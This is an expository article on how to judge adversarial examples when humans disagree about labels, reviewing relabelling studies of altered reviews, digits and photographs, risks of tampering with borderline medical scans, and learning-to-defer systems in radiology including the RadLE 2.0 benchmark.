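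Evaluators can instead compare the model's probability for a label with the share of readers who chose it, much as soft labels do in ordinary scoring. Under one such rule, a changed input counts as adversarial if the model was within 25 percentage points of the readers before the change and is more than 25 points away afterwards. The gap here grows from 5 points to 50, so the review counts. This rule accounts for changes in the readers' labels as well as the model's output, but ten readers are too few for a precise comparison. Six out of ten is compatible with a true share from about 26% to 88%, and at 26% the gap would be only 16 points. The 25-point limit is also arbitrary, and a model that stayed at 95% would exceed it despite still giving the most popular label.

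The table shows how the results vary with the number of readers who still call the changed review positive. The model's probability is 0.10 in every row.

| Readers who still choose "positive" | Original label | Majority label | Near-unanimity | Comparison with readers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| 6 of 10 | Counts | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
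| 4 of 10 | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| 1 of 10 | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

Near-unanimity is the safest of these rules for claiming that a model has definitely made a mistake. Comparing the model with the readers' share is better for testing whether it overreacts to small changes, if there are enough readers. Keeping the original label takes little effort, but it is sound only if somebody has checked that changes of that kind don't affect the correct label.

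Henderson and colleagues propose a measure that does not require a correct label:

adversarial gain = change in the model's output / change in the input

They compare the gain for an attack with the gain for ordinary pairs of texts, which averaged 0.85 in their sentiment test. The change from "dumb" to "ineffective" had a gain of 4.94. Another attack added "cram cheesy" to a line that praised a film as among an actor's best, and the classifier switched to "negative". The gain was only 1.34, and they consider this switch less likely to be a mistake because the new words may have changed the meaning.

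The result depends on how well software can measure a change in meaning. In a third example, an attack added two words and the software detected no change in meaning, so the gain was infinite. Readers could supply a better measure. In the invented case, the model moved 85 points and the readers moved 30, a ratio of 2.8.

### When the correct label changes but the answer doesn't

A model can also fail by keeping its answer when an edit changes the correct label. Suppose someone edits "I would happily watch it again" to "I would hardly watch it again", and the model still answers "positive". A test that keeps the original label would wrongly mark this answer as correct.

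Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such inputs invariance adversarial examples. If f is the model and O is the oracle, a changed input x\* qualifies when:

- f(x\*) = f(x), so the model's answer is the same;
- O(x\*) ≠ O(x), so the correct label is different, and x\* still belongs to a recognisable class;
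- x\* is within the chosen distance of x.

These failures are possible when the limit on the size of a change is too large. Goodfellow's slides include a handwritten 4 and 9 in which no pixel differs by more than 0.76, on a scale from 0 to 1. An image halfway between them is within 0.38 of both. If a test allows changes of up to 0.4 and keeps the original label, the correct answer for the halfway image is whichever digit the attacker started from. People would probably also disagree about which digit it shows.

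A stricter limit would exclude the halfway image, but it would also exclude larger changes that leave the digit readable, and a model might fail on those. Tramèr and colleagues prove that no simple measure of distance is likely to solve this problem. A measure that always put inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone could use it to classify a new input by finding the nearest labelled one.

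To test how often small changes alter a label, the team showed original and altered digits to 40 people. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. Everyone gave the same answer for 98 of 100 unaltered images. The paper reports that an attack that typically changed only about 25 pixels gave 55 of 100 images a new label, while 34 kept their old label and 18 had no consensus. These figures add up to 107, so at least one is wrong. Even so, the attack made people disagree about images that had been clear.

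Another attack could change every pixel by up to 0.4. An automated version changed the label of 37% of the images, and a version that one of the researchers edited by hand changed the label of 88%. The team used these images to test a model that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of the standard test images, to keep giving the correct original label after any change within this limit.

The model's answers matched the original labels for 96% of the automatically altered images but matched people's new labels for only 63%. On the 50 images edited by hand, the model's answers matched people's labels 12% of the time. The guarantee's proof is correct, but it covers agreement with the original labels, which people no longer considered right for many of these images.

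Some of the gap between 96% and 63% may come from ambiguous digits. When comparing models with people, the team used the most common human answer, even if fewer than 70% gave it. The hand-edited images are stronger evidence, because at least 70% of people agreed on a new label for most of them.

Training a model to ignore small changes seems to make these failures more common. On digits whose label changed after the few-pixel attack, an ordinary model agreed with people 80% of the time, while five models defended against adversarial examples agreed 27% to 58% of the time. *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (2018) therefore proposes comparing defences by how many of a model's apparent mistakes are real. In its test, strong alterations aimed at a defended model did change the label. But only one person labelled each image, so the test can't distinguish a changed label from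 an ambiguous image.

Small objects make it harder to set a safe limit on changes to an image. Tramèr and colleagues note that a change that is slight when measured by pixels can completely cover a small object in a photograph. A lung nodule may take up a tiny part of an X-ray, so removing it could count as a smaller change than adding harmless noise to the whole image.

### Do models fail, or do people disagree?

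An input that seems to fool a model may simply be one that people disagree about. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) reports on CATS4ML, a contest that makes it possible to distinguish model errors from human disagreement. Ten participants searched a large collection of photographs for images they thought a machine had labelled wrongly. Nobody altered the images, so they are adversarial only in Goodfellow's broad sense.

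The participants submitted 10,668 different pairs of an image and a label such as "bird", "muffin" or "coach". Nineteen people judged whether each label fitted its image, answering "yes" or "no", and 14 others judged most of the pairs again. The team counted a pair as clear if at least 66% of the answers agreed, then tested six image classifiers on the clear pairs.

| Result | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
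|---|---|---|
| No 66% majority among people | 4,104 | 38.5% |
| Clear label, all six models right | 1,784 | 16.7% |
| Clear label, one to five models wrong | 4,070 | 38.2% |
| Clear label, all six models wrong | 710 | 6.7% |

Participants looking for machine mistakes found a clear failure by at least one model in about 45% of their submissions. In nearly as many (4,104 pairs), people disagreed too much to establish whether a model was wrong. Accepting any majority would have labelled most of these pairs and mixed the two groups together. The models date from 2015 to 2022, so current ones may fail on fewer of the clear pairs. Participants chose the images because they looked difficult, so these proportions do not apply to ordinary photographs.

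Pairs without a 66% majority include those where many raters answered "unsure" and those where raters gave opposite answers. Raters reached no such majority on 87% of the pairs labelled "coach", but on only 8% of those labelled "chopsticks". A photograph often can't show whether someone is a coach, or whether a person in a white coat is a physician. Raters also applied different standards. For one image, 92% of American raters accepted the label "bird", while 86% of Indian raters were unsure.

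The second group of raters saw the machine's answer and judged whether it was correct. Of the pairs that both groups rated, 35.8% changed category among "clear yes", "clear no" and "ambiguous". Only 15 of more than 8,000 switched between clear yes and clear no, so almost all the changes were into or out of "ambiguous". Parrish and colleagues attribute this to the wording and presentation of the task. But the second group was also smaller and had different people in it, and nobody repeated the original question with new raters. Some pairs near the 66% line would probably have changed category even if the question had stayed the same.

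Selecting inputs because models fail on them can also increase the share of ambiguous inputs. Suppose 900 of 1,000 texts are clear and the other 100 split readers 60 to 40, and one randomly chosen reader labels each text. A model that misclassifies 5% of the clear texts and always gives the more popular answer on the disputed ones will appear to fail on about 45 clear texts and 40 disputed ones. Disputed texts make up 10% of the test but 47% of the apparent failures. If the model misclassifies only 1% of the clear texts, disputed texts make up 82% of the apparent failures.

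This may explain a result in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). The researchers used an algorithm to remove examples that a model found easy. When they used a stronger model, annotators agreed less about the remaining examples. The researchers could not tell whether those examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. *Defuse* (2021) found a smaller effect for images of digits. Annotators agreed slightly less about images from regions where a model made mistakes, but agreement was high overall.

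### Tampering with borderline medical images

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues warn in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) that an attacker could exploit disagreement among doctors. If someone alters a scan of an obviously healthy lung and the model reports a tumour, a radiologist who checks the scan will notice the error. On a borderline scan, some specialists would have given the model's answer from the unaltered image. A reviewer who disagrees with the model can't easily tell whether someone altered the image, the model made an ordinary mistake, or the answer is a defensible reading.

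More specialист opinions may not help detect tampering. If 40% of specialists would call the original scan abnormal, a model's answer of "abnormal" is no sign that the scan was altered. Tampering might show up as a pattern over many cases, for example if one clinic's borderline scans nearly always received the diagnosis that paid more. A later biopsy could show that a diagnosis was wrong, but not why the model gave it.

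Comparing a scan with a secure copy of the original would reveal an alteration without anyone having to settle the diagnosis. Finlayson and colleagues expect that checking images at every stage would be extremely costly and hard to implement. Hospitals could limit the damage by using AI only on clear scans, but the team thinks AI is likely to be most valuable in borderline cases.

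## How often do adversarial inputs mislead people too?

When people label adversarially altered texts, they confirm the original label for between about half and more than 90% of them, depending on the attack, the kind of text, and how the researchers count doubtful answers. Most tests reuse the original label even if the attack changed the text's sentiment. In that case, a model that correctly labels the new sentiment is marked wrong, and a person who gives the text a new label has not been misled.

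### Altered and unaltered reviews

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) compared people's labels for altered and unaltered English reviews of films and services, each at most 50 words long. Nine automatic attack methods had produced the altered reviews by replacing words until a sentiment classifier changed its answer. Each of 378 participants labelled five altered reviews and five originals as positive or negative. No participant saw both versions of the same review.

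Participants gave the dataset's label to 88.8% of the original reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones, so the alterations account for a drop of about 17 percentage points. With 1,890 answers of each kind, the margin of error on that drop is roughly 2.5 points either way, or somewhat more because each person gave several answers. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.1% of altered reviews in a different class from the original, but that figure is correct only if people would have agreed with every label on the original reviews. Participants rejected 11.2% of those labels. Some of the labels were probably wrong, some reviews were ambiguous, and some participants must have made mistakes. The same things happen with altered reviews.

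A 17-point drop can mean that the attacks affected more than 17% of the reviews. If they completely reversed the sentiment of some reviews and left the others as clear as before, readers would still give a reversed review its old label 11% of the time, through the same kinds of error. About 22% of the reviews would then have to be reversed to produce the drop. If the attacks instead made some reviews so unclear that readers split evenly, about 44% would have to be affected.

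The average also conceals large differences between attack methods:

| Attack method | Altered reviews given the dataset's label | Drop from the originals, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 33 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 33 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 25 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 18 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 14 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 5 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 3 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 1 |

For the last four methods, the difference from the originals was not statistically significant. Each method had only about 200 answers, so a real drop of several points could have gone undetected. Even so, copying the original label is clearly much safer with TextFooler than with BAE.

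Reviews with more altered words were no less likely to keep their label, which is plausible because one word can determine the sentiment of a short review. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attack that changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The classifier switched its label to "positive", as most readers would.

### Reversed or just unclear?

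Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues had to label each review "positive" or "negative", even if they could not make sense of it. Some of the altered reviews were evidently hard to follow. On a clarity scale from 1 (not clear) to 4 (very clear), participants rated the altered reviews 2.60 on average, compared with 3.44 for the originals.

*Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) reports a small check of several versions of one attack method on short Yelp reviews. Two annotators judged the sentiment and could answer that they were unable to tell. The table shows the results for the versions that did worst and best at keeping the original sentiment. Its last column gives the results calculated for a forced choice, assuming the annotators would have guessed whenever they were unable to tell.

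| Version of the attack | Original sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Unable to judge | Original label under a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 12% | 8% | 80% | 52% |
| Best | 68% | 2% | 30% | 83% |

The annotators found that few reviews in the worst version had the opposite sentiment and many had no clear sentiment. If they had been forced to choose a sentiment, that version would have seemed to reverse about half of the reviews. The 55.4% for BAE and CLARE could have a similar explanation, though the sample was small and came from a different kind of attack.

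If an adversarial edit has clearly made a review negative, a model that answers "negative" is right, but evaluators have no good reason to mark either answer right or wrong if nobody can tell what the review means.

### Reviews altered by people

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested whether people preserve a review's meaning better than software does when changing words to fool a classifier. They asked 43 crowdworkers to replace words in film reviews while keeping the meaning and grammar intact, and showed them the classifier's answer after each attempt. Four automatic methods altered the same 170 reviews. Other people then rated the sentiment of each version from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.55 raters per text.

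Among the altered texts that changed the classifier's answer, 82% to 93% of the machine-made ones kept the original sentiment, depending on the method, but only 58% of the human-made ones did. The workers who wrote the human-made texts may have found it easiest to change the classifier's answer by changing the sentiment. The study doesn't show whether they misunderstood the instructions, ignored them, or misjudged how others would read the result.

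The percentages for the automatic methods are higher than Dyrmishi and colleagues found. BAE kept the sentiment of 82% of reviews here, compared with 55.4% in their study, and PSO kept 82%, compared with 63.5%. One likely reason is that these film reviews were often much longer than 50 words, and a changed word matters less when the rest of the review is unambiguous. In one review, an attack changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", but raters still gave the whole review the lowest possible score.

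The method of counting probably also raised the percentages. Mozes and colleagues averaged the ratings for each text, which cancels out some individual slips, and they excluded 80 texts with an average of exactly 3, whose sentiment was hardest to determine.

### The TCAB benchmark

Asthana and colleagues counted doubtful texts differently and got much lower figures. Their dataset, TCAB, contains 1.5 million altered texts that changed a classifier's answer. For 5,581 of these, they asked five crowdworkers to rate each text's sentiment or abusiveness from 1 to 5, and used the median rating.

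| Dataset | Task | Altered texts that kept their label |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Change (tweets) | Sentiment | 48.3% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Sentiment | 50.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Sentiment | 52.4% |
| Hatebase (tweets) | Abuse | 80.7% |
| Wikipedia (comments) | Abuse | 81.2% |
| Civil Comments (comments) | Abuse | 81.3% |

Asthana and colleagues counted a positive text as keeping its label only if its median rating was above 3, and a negative text only if its median was below 3. A median of exactly 3 counted as a lost label, except for neutral tweets. If five workers rated an altered positive review 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, Mozes and colleagues would count it as still positive because its average is 3.4, but Asthana and colleagues would count its label as lost because its median is 3.

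This rule probably explains part of the gap between 52.4% for IMDB and the 82% to 93% in the previous study, but the two studies also used different raters and shared only some attack methods. The TCAB percentages are also raw figures. They include any disagreement the workers would have had with the labels of unaltered texts, so they do not show that the attacks changed the sentiment of half the reviews.

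Abuse labels still applied after the attack much more often than sentiment labels did. The attackers altered only abusive comments. A comment with several insults is still abusive after one of them changes, but a short review may have only one word that expresses an opinion. The overall figure of 67.6% combines the two tasks, so it doesn't describe either one well.

### Correcting the failure rate

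Suppose evaluators alter 200 reviews that a model had classified correctly, and the model changes its answer on 100 of them. If every altered review keeps its original label, the model's failure rate is 50%. If readers confirm the original label for 72 of those 100 reviews, the corrected failure rate is 72 out of 200, or 36%.

The 17-point drop estimates how much disagreement the attack caused. This correction uses the raw 72% instead, because the corrected failure rate counts only the reviews for which readers confirm that the model is wrong, which excludes any review whose label was doubtful from the start.

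The correction is imprecise because only one person read each review, and readers will have rejected some of the 28 labels by mistake. If the readers behaved like the participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, and the attack had reversed the sentiment of some reviews, the real failure rate would be about 39%. If the attack had made some reviews unclear instead, the model would have clearly failed on about 28% of the 200 reviews, and another 22% would have no clear right answer. Several readers per review and an "unclear" option would help distinguish these cases.

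Evaluators should specifically relabel the texts on which the model changed its answer. In the study by Mozes and colleagues, human-made alterations kept the sentiment in 58% of the cases where the classifier changed its answer and 90% of the cases where it did not. This difference is unsurprising, because a classifier should change its answer when the sentiment changes. Across all the human-made alterations, about 74% kept the sentiment. Correcting the classifier's failure rate with that average would give 36%, whereas using the 58% gives 28%.

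The correction can also change which attack looks strongest. The last column below is the product of the other two, and it is approximate because of the excluded texts.

| Source of the alterations | Changed the classifier's answer | Of those, kept their sentiment | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99% | 93% | 92% |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| People | 49% | 58% | 28% |
| BAE | 43% | 82% | 35% |
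| Genetic | 38% | 86% | 33% |

Before the correction, people seem better than BAE and Genetic at making the classifier fail. After it, they are worse than both.

The reviews on which a model keeps its answer also need checking. In the example of 200 reviews, suppose 10 of the 100 on which the model kept its answer had changed sentiment. The model is wrong about those 10 too, so it has made 82 mistakes in total, a rate of 41%.

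The classifiers in these studies were small models from 2018 and 2019, so their failure rates are mainly of historical interest. Stronger models make the correction more important. Suppose an attack reverses the sentiment of 40 out of 200 reviews, and evaluators use the altered reviews to test an older model and a newer one:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its answer on the 160 reviews that keep their sentiment | 60 | 8 |
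| Changes its answer on the 40 reviews with reversed sentiment | 30 | 38 |
| Failure rate with copied labels | 45% | 23% |
| Failure rate with corrected labels | 35% | 5% |

When edited reviews keep the labels of the originals, the newer model seems to fail about half as often as the older one, but it actually fails a seventh as often. The older model misclassifies 70 reviews, including 10 where the edit reversed the sentiment and the model didn't change its answer. The newer model misclassifies 10, including 2 of that kind. Most of the newer model's apparent failures are correct answers to reviews whose sentiment was reversed.

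### AdvGLUE and unanimous annotators

Evaluators can also remove doubtful texts before the test. For AdvGLUE, a 2021 benchmark, researchers used 14 attack methods to alter texts from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, and had people check the results. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that around 90% of the altered texts either changed the original meaning or failed to get a unanimous answer from the annotators. The benchmark contains 5,000 human-verified texts, according to Asthana and colleagues.

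The 90% rejection rate combines changed meanings with split votes, so it does not measure how many texts had the wrong label. A text can change its meaning without changing its label. When Dyrmishi and colleagues showed participants altered reviews beside the originals, the average score for preserving the meaning was only 2.11 out of 4, although most altered reviews kept their label.

Unanimity is a strict requirement even for unaltered texts. If each reader independently confirms 89% of the original labels, three readers will all confirm only 70% of them, and five readers only 56%. These shares would be higher if most disagreements concerned the same few reviews, but some of the rejected texts would probably have failed the rule even without alteration.

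Requiring all the annotators to confirm the original label makes the remaining texts clearer than the ones an attacker could use. Suppose that, of 1,000 altered texts, 500 are clear, with 95% of readers confirming the original label, and 500 are ambiguous, with 60% confirming it. The table shows how many texts would pass under this rule.

| Annotators | Clear texts kept | Ambiguous texts kept | Clear texts as a share of the test |
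|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 3 | 429 | 108 | 80% |
| 5 | 387 | 39 | 91% |

A model's score on such a test applies mainly to clear texts, as it does with the sentiment datasets that dropped disputed texts. It doesn't predict how often the model would fail across all the texts an attack produces.

Annotators can also agree that an altered text is acceptable without agreeing on its label. Cao and colleagues built a benchmark of altered Tibetan texts by having three annotators compare each text with its original and score how acceptable the alteration was from 1 to 5. A text entered the benchmark only if all three gave it a 4 or 5. This procedure is good at rejecting alterations that change the meaning, but it could accept an ambiguous text if the original was just as ambiguous. To detect such texts, annotators would have to label them without seeing the originals.

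A filtered benchmark also becomes less useful as models improve. The AdvGLUE texts came from attacks on versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and Cao and colleagues argue that newer models may be immune to some of them. They recommend generating and checking new texts when new models appear. A high score on the old texts would not show how a newer model handles attacks designed for it.

### Photographs with one label

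Photographs can be ambiguous because they show several objects. If a photograph of a desk shows both a laptop and a mug, an attacker could switch a model's answer from "laptop" to "mug" and claim success, although both are correct. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) rule this out by defining adversarial examples only for images with exactly one correct label. They chose 2,966 ImageNet photographs that, according to an earlier relabelling, each showed one object from the dataset's categories. The model under attack also had to classify each photograph correctly and with high confidence.

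This selection removes a source of false successes, but it limits the results to photographs with a single recognised object. It also does not guarantee that the altered image is clear. The definition requires people to give both versions the same label, but the study's 346 participants instead rated how likely it was that each image had been modified, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

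Participants noticed the alterations from all six attack methods. Average ratings ranged from −1.69 to −0.52 for altered images and from 0.59 to 1.03 for real photographs. Someone can notice that a lizard is an odd colour and still see that it is a lizard, so these ratings don't show that the alterations changed the correct label. The correct label is less certain for one method, ACA, because Fazlija and colleagues describe its output as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with an abstract version of the main object. People might no longer recognise some of those objects, so a model that didn't recognise them would not necessarily have made a mistake.

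The handwritten digit study in the previous section is better evidence about labels, because participants had to name the digit, and changing a few pixels often changed their answer.

Software cannot yet dependably replace human raters in this task. Fazlija and colleagues gave the same rating scale to GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts images. On average, it rated the altered images as modified for five of the six attack methods. For the sixth, AdvPP, its average rating was 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people's average was −0.52.

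### Relabelling medical images

Film reviews and everyday photographs are a poor guide to how often an altered scan would mislead a doctor. A study of that question would need a baseline from unaltered scans of similar difficulty, like the baseline in the sentiment study. In *CheXpert*, individual radiologists reading unaltered X-rays matched the panel's label 95% of the time when the panel was unanimous, but only 63% of the time when it had split three to two.

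Suppose radiologists reject the original label for 40% of a set of altered X-rays. The alteration could account for about 35 percentage points of that disagreement if the panel that assigned the original labels had been unanimous on every X-ray, but only about 3 points if the panel had split three to two on every one. Without labels for comparable unaltered X-rays, the same 40% could therefore come from an attack that misleads radiologists or from one that barely affects them.

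Some cancers are hard to see on the original scan. To find out whether an alteration misled radiologists, researchers therefore need to know how radiologists read the unaltered scan, even when a biopsy or follow-up has established the diagnosis.

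## Does sending difficult cases to a human improve results?

An AI system that uses deferral decides some cases itself and sends a person the ones its developers expect a person to judge better. Results improve only if the person does judge those cases better, which is hard to establish when experts disagree about them.

### The learning-to-defer objective

The simplest rule is to send a human every case in which the AI's confidence falls below some level, such as 80%. This rule ignores how well the human would do. A blurred X-ray may leave both the AI and a radiologist guessing, in which case sending it to the radiologist wastes their time.

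Learning to defer is a training method that compares the two. Developers collect cases for which they have the AI's answer, a person's answer and the ground truth, y. They then train a second model, the router, to choose who decides each case. Its aim is to minimise

the AI's mistakes on the cases it keeps + the person's mistakes on the cases it passes on + c × the number of cases it passes on

Here c is the cost of one review, measured in mistakes. If c is 0.05, twenty reviews cost as much as one mistake. For a single case x, the router should defer when

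P(person's answer = y | x) − P(AI's answer = y | x) > c

A mistake is any answer that differs from the ground-truth label y, so the probabilities of a human mistake and an AI mistake both depend on how y is defined. If y is a panel's majority label, the router learns to send a person the cases where a person agrees with the panel more often than the AI does. If y is a biopsy result, it learns to send the cases where a person diagnoses the disease more accurately than the AI does.

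### The same system under two reference standards

Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases are ambiguous. The AI is right on 96% of the clear cases and 60% of the ambiguous ones, and it passes all the ambiguous ones to clinicians. The clinicians match the panel's label on 63% of them, as the *CheXpert* radiologists did when their panel split three to two. Biopsies later show that the clinicians were right on 80% of the ambiguous cases, while the other rates stay the same.

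| | AI alone | Deferral, scored against the panel | Deferral, scored against the biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases right (of 800) | 768 | 768 | 768 |
| Ambiguous cases right (of 200) | 120 | 126 | 160 |
| Score | 88.8% | 89.4% | 92.8% |

Deferral raises accuracy by 0.6 points when answers are scored against the panel's labels and by 4 points when the same answers are scored against the biopsy. Clinicians must review about 33 cases to gain one correct answer by the panel's labels, which a hospital might reasonably consider a waste of their time, but only five by the biopsy.

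The smaller gain would also be hard to distinguish from chance. If the AI and the clinicians make mistakes independently, the six-case difference has a standard error of about 10 cases. A test would need roughly 2,100 ambiguous cases for the same proportional gain to reach two standard errors. The 40-case gain is more than four standard errors.

If the panel is often wrong, clinicians can be right more often than they agree with it. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, if the clinicians and the panel make mistakes independently, these figures imply that the panel was right on about 72% of the ambiguous cases. The panel could be wrong this often if it saw only an image while the clinicians also had the patient's history.

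If biopsy had shown that the clinicians were right on only half of the ambiguous cases, deferring these cases to them would have lowered the score to 86.8%.

The choice of standard also affects which cases the router sends to clinicians. With c at 0.05, a router trained on the panel's labels would keep all 200 ambiguous cases, because the clinicians' advantage of 3 percentage points is less than the 5-point penalty for a review, while a router trained on biopsy results would send them all, because the advantage is 20 points.

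These calculations assume that the router identifies every ambiguous case. If it sent clinicians only half of those cases, plus 100 clear ones on which clinicians matched the panel 95% of the time, the gain in agreement with the panel would shrink from six cases to two.

### A test on real X-ray readings

Studies of learning to defer have usually simulated the human answers, but *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings from the Collab-CXR dataset. To collect this dataset, Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (*A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, 2025) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past cases, with and without an AI's predictions, and to estimate the probability of each of 104 findings. The AI covered 14 of these findings.

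Sun and colleagues tested the usual form of deferral, which sends each case either to the AI or to a radiologist. They also tested a version that adds a third option, sending the case to a radiologist together with the AI's prediction.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI | 92.3% |
| Deferral to radiologists without AI | 92.0% |
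| Deferral with optional AI guidance | 97.5% |

The usual form of deferral did no better than the AI alone. The version with optional guidance beat every baseline by more than 5 points while deferring 38.2% of cases.

However, the router did not get this result by recognising difficult X-rays. A router given only the name of the finding also reached 97.5%, and adding information about the image did not raise its accuracy. Such a router has to treat all X-rays alike, for example by leaving every decision about fractures to the AI and sending every decision about enlarged hearts to a radiologist. Assigning each finding to whoever is better at it could be useful, but it doesn't separate clear fractures from doubtful ones.

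This router would also save less work than the deferral rate suggests. It decides separately for each finding on an X-ray, so if it always sends certain findings to a person, a radiologist still has to open every X-ray.

The size of the gain is surprising too. A router that knows only the finding benefits from guidance only where guided radiologists beat both the AI and unguided radiologists. To explain the gain, their advantage would have to average more than 5 points across the 14 findings, yet guided radiologists were only 0.4 points better than unguided ones overall. Another possible explanation is that the usual form of deferral missed gains available to it. Sun and colleagues suggest that it overfitted, learning accidental patterns in a fairly small dataset. That is less convincing for a choice between two readers on 14 findings, which leaves little to overfit. The result needs repeating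 on other patients.

In this test, different radiologists had read different X-rays, so the team pooled their estimates into a single "radiologist" answer for each finding. A hospital that defers a case to whoever is on duty gets one person's reading, which may be less accurate than a pooled one.

The labels were also opinions because, as Moehring and colleagues explain, most chest findings have no definitive diagnosis. The dataset offers two substitutes. One combines the readings of five specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, who each read all 324 cases. The other averages the estimates of participants in the experiment who had the patient's history but no AI, excluding the participant being evaluated.

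Sun and colleagues do not say whether they used the Mount Sinai labels or the participants' average as ground truth. The Mount Sinai labels would be fairly independent of the radiologists in the test. The participants' average would favour unguided radiologists if it included some of the readings being evaluated. Neither would show whether deferral improved diagnosis of the patients' actual conditions.

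Some of the Mount Sinai labels could also have been different. Moehring and colleagues tested whether the specialists' average probability differed from 50%. It did in a majority of cases at the 5% significance level, but in the rest the difference was not significant. The dataset includes each specialist's answers, so researchers could report the gain from deferral separately for cases where the specialists agreed and where they disagreed.

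Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern on two larger datasets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, where deferral with guidance reached 98.8% and 96.9%. The human readings were real, but the team simulated the AI and the guided radiologists by randomly reversing some correct labels, at a rate that depended on the finding. An AI simulated this way is as likely to be wrong about an obvious pneumonia as about a faint one. Real AI systems and radiologists often misread the same images, and deferral helps least on those.

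### Choosing which expert to ask

A hospital with several specialists can also choose who receives a case. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, do this with conformal prediction sets, which are sets of labels that contain the correct one at a stated rate. Their method needs no trained router:

1. Find the AI's prediction set for the new case.
2. If it contains one label, accept that label.
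3. If it contains several, look up how well each expert has told those labels apart in the past.
4. Send the case to the expert with the best record.

They call an expert's record on a particular set of labels segregativity:

segregativity = correct answers / past cases where both the correct label and the expert's answer are in the set

A dermatologist who is very good at telling melanoma from haemangioma can receive those cases despite a mediocre record on rashes. A higher stated rate produces larger prediction sets, so the AI sends more cases to a human.

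The formula's weakness is that it ignores answers outside the set. Suppose two dermatologists have each seen 20 melanomas and 20 haemangiomas. The first gets 36 of the 40 right and confuses the two conditions in the other four, for a segregativity of 90%. The second gets every haemangioma right but calls half the melanomas ordinary moles. Those ten mistakes don't count, because "ordinary mole" is not in the set, so the second dermatologist scores 30 out of 30 and receives the case. Ignoring such mistakes would make sense if the expert had to choose a label from the set, but in this method the expert can give any diagnosis.

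Bary and colleagues tested the method on about 10,000 images of skin lesions, with three AI models and nine computer-generated experts. The models were 81% to 84% accurate alone, and the best expert was 81% accurate. Together they reached 90% to 91%, with experts deciding about a third of the cases. The strongest trained method performed about as well but needed 8,000 labels from each expert instead of 840.

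The experts' mistakes were simulated, so the test shows that the method can use complementary skills when they exist, but not that real dermatologists have them. In a second test, using everyday photographs and real people's answers, the method was 99.2% to 99.5% accurate and passed between half and two-thirds of the images to a person.

Bary and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an expert is equally good at all cases with the same label. This matters for disputed cases, because someone who reliably separates textbook melanomas from haemangiomas may do no better than colleagues on a lesion that looks like both. The method also uses the ground truth to help choose the expert. If the past cases carry majority labels, it favours whoever agrees most often with the majority, and a specialist who was right when the majority was wrong gets a worse record.

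### RadLE 2.0

Deferral depends on an AI identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong, and some benchmarks now test this. Radiology's Last Exam, or RadLE, is a collection of difficult cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) told AI models taking the first version to give a single diagnosis and no statement of uncertainty. Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows the answer "I don't know" and asks for a confidence rating from 0 to 4.

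The technology news site The Decoder describes the new version, which has 200 cases, in *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The lab tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists. A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists' accuracy.

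The maximum works out to 10 points per case. A model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 4 points on average by answering with full confidence (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10), so it would score higher by abstaining. The lab found that several models would have scored much higher if they had abstained more often.

Under the same rule, a model with a 60% chance of being right gains 2 points on average by claiming full confidence. If a lower confidence rating halves both the reward and the penalty, choosing it gains only 1 point. A model would therefore get the best average score by claiming full confidence whenever it estimated that its answer was more likely right than wrong.

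A separate handover index combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone and how well it hands over uncertain ones. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first. The Decoder does not say how the lab established the reference answers for version 2.0. The lab has announced a full scientific paper.

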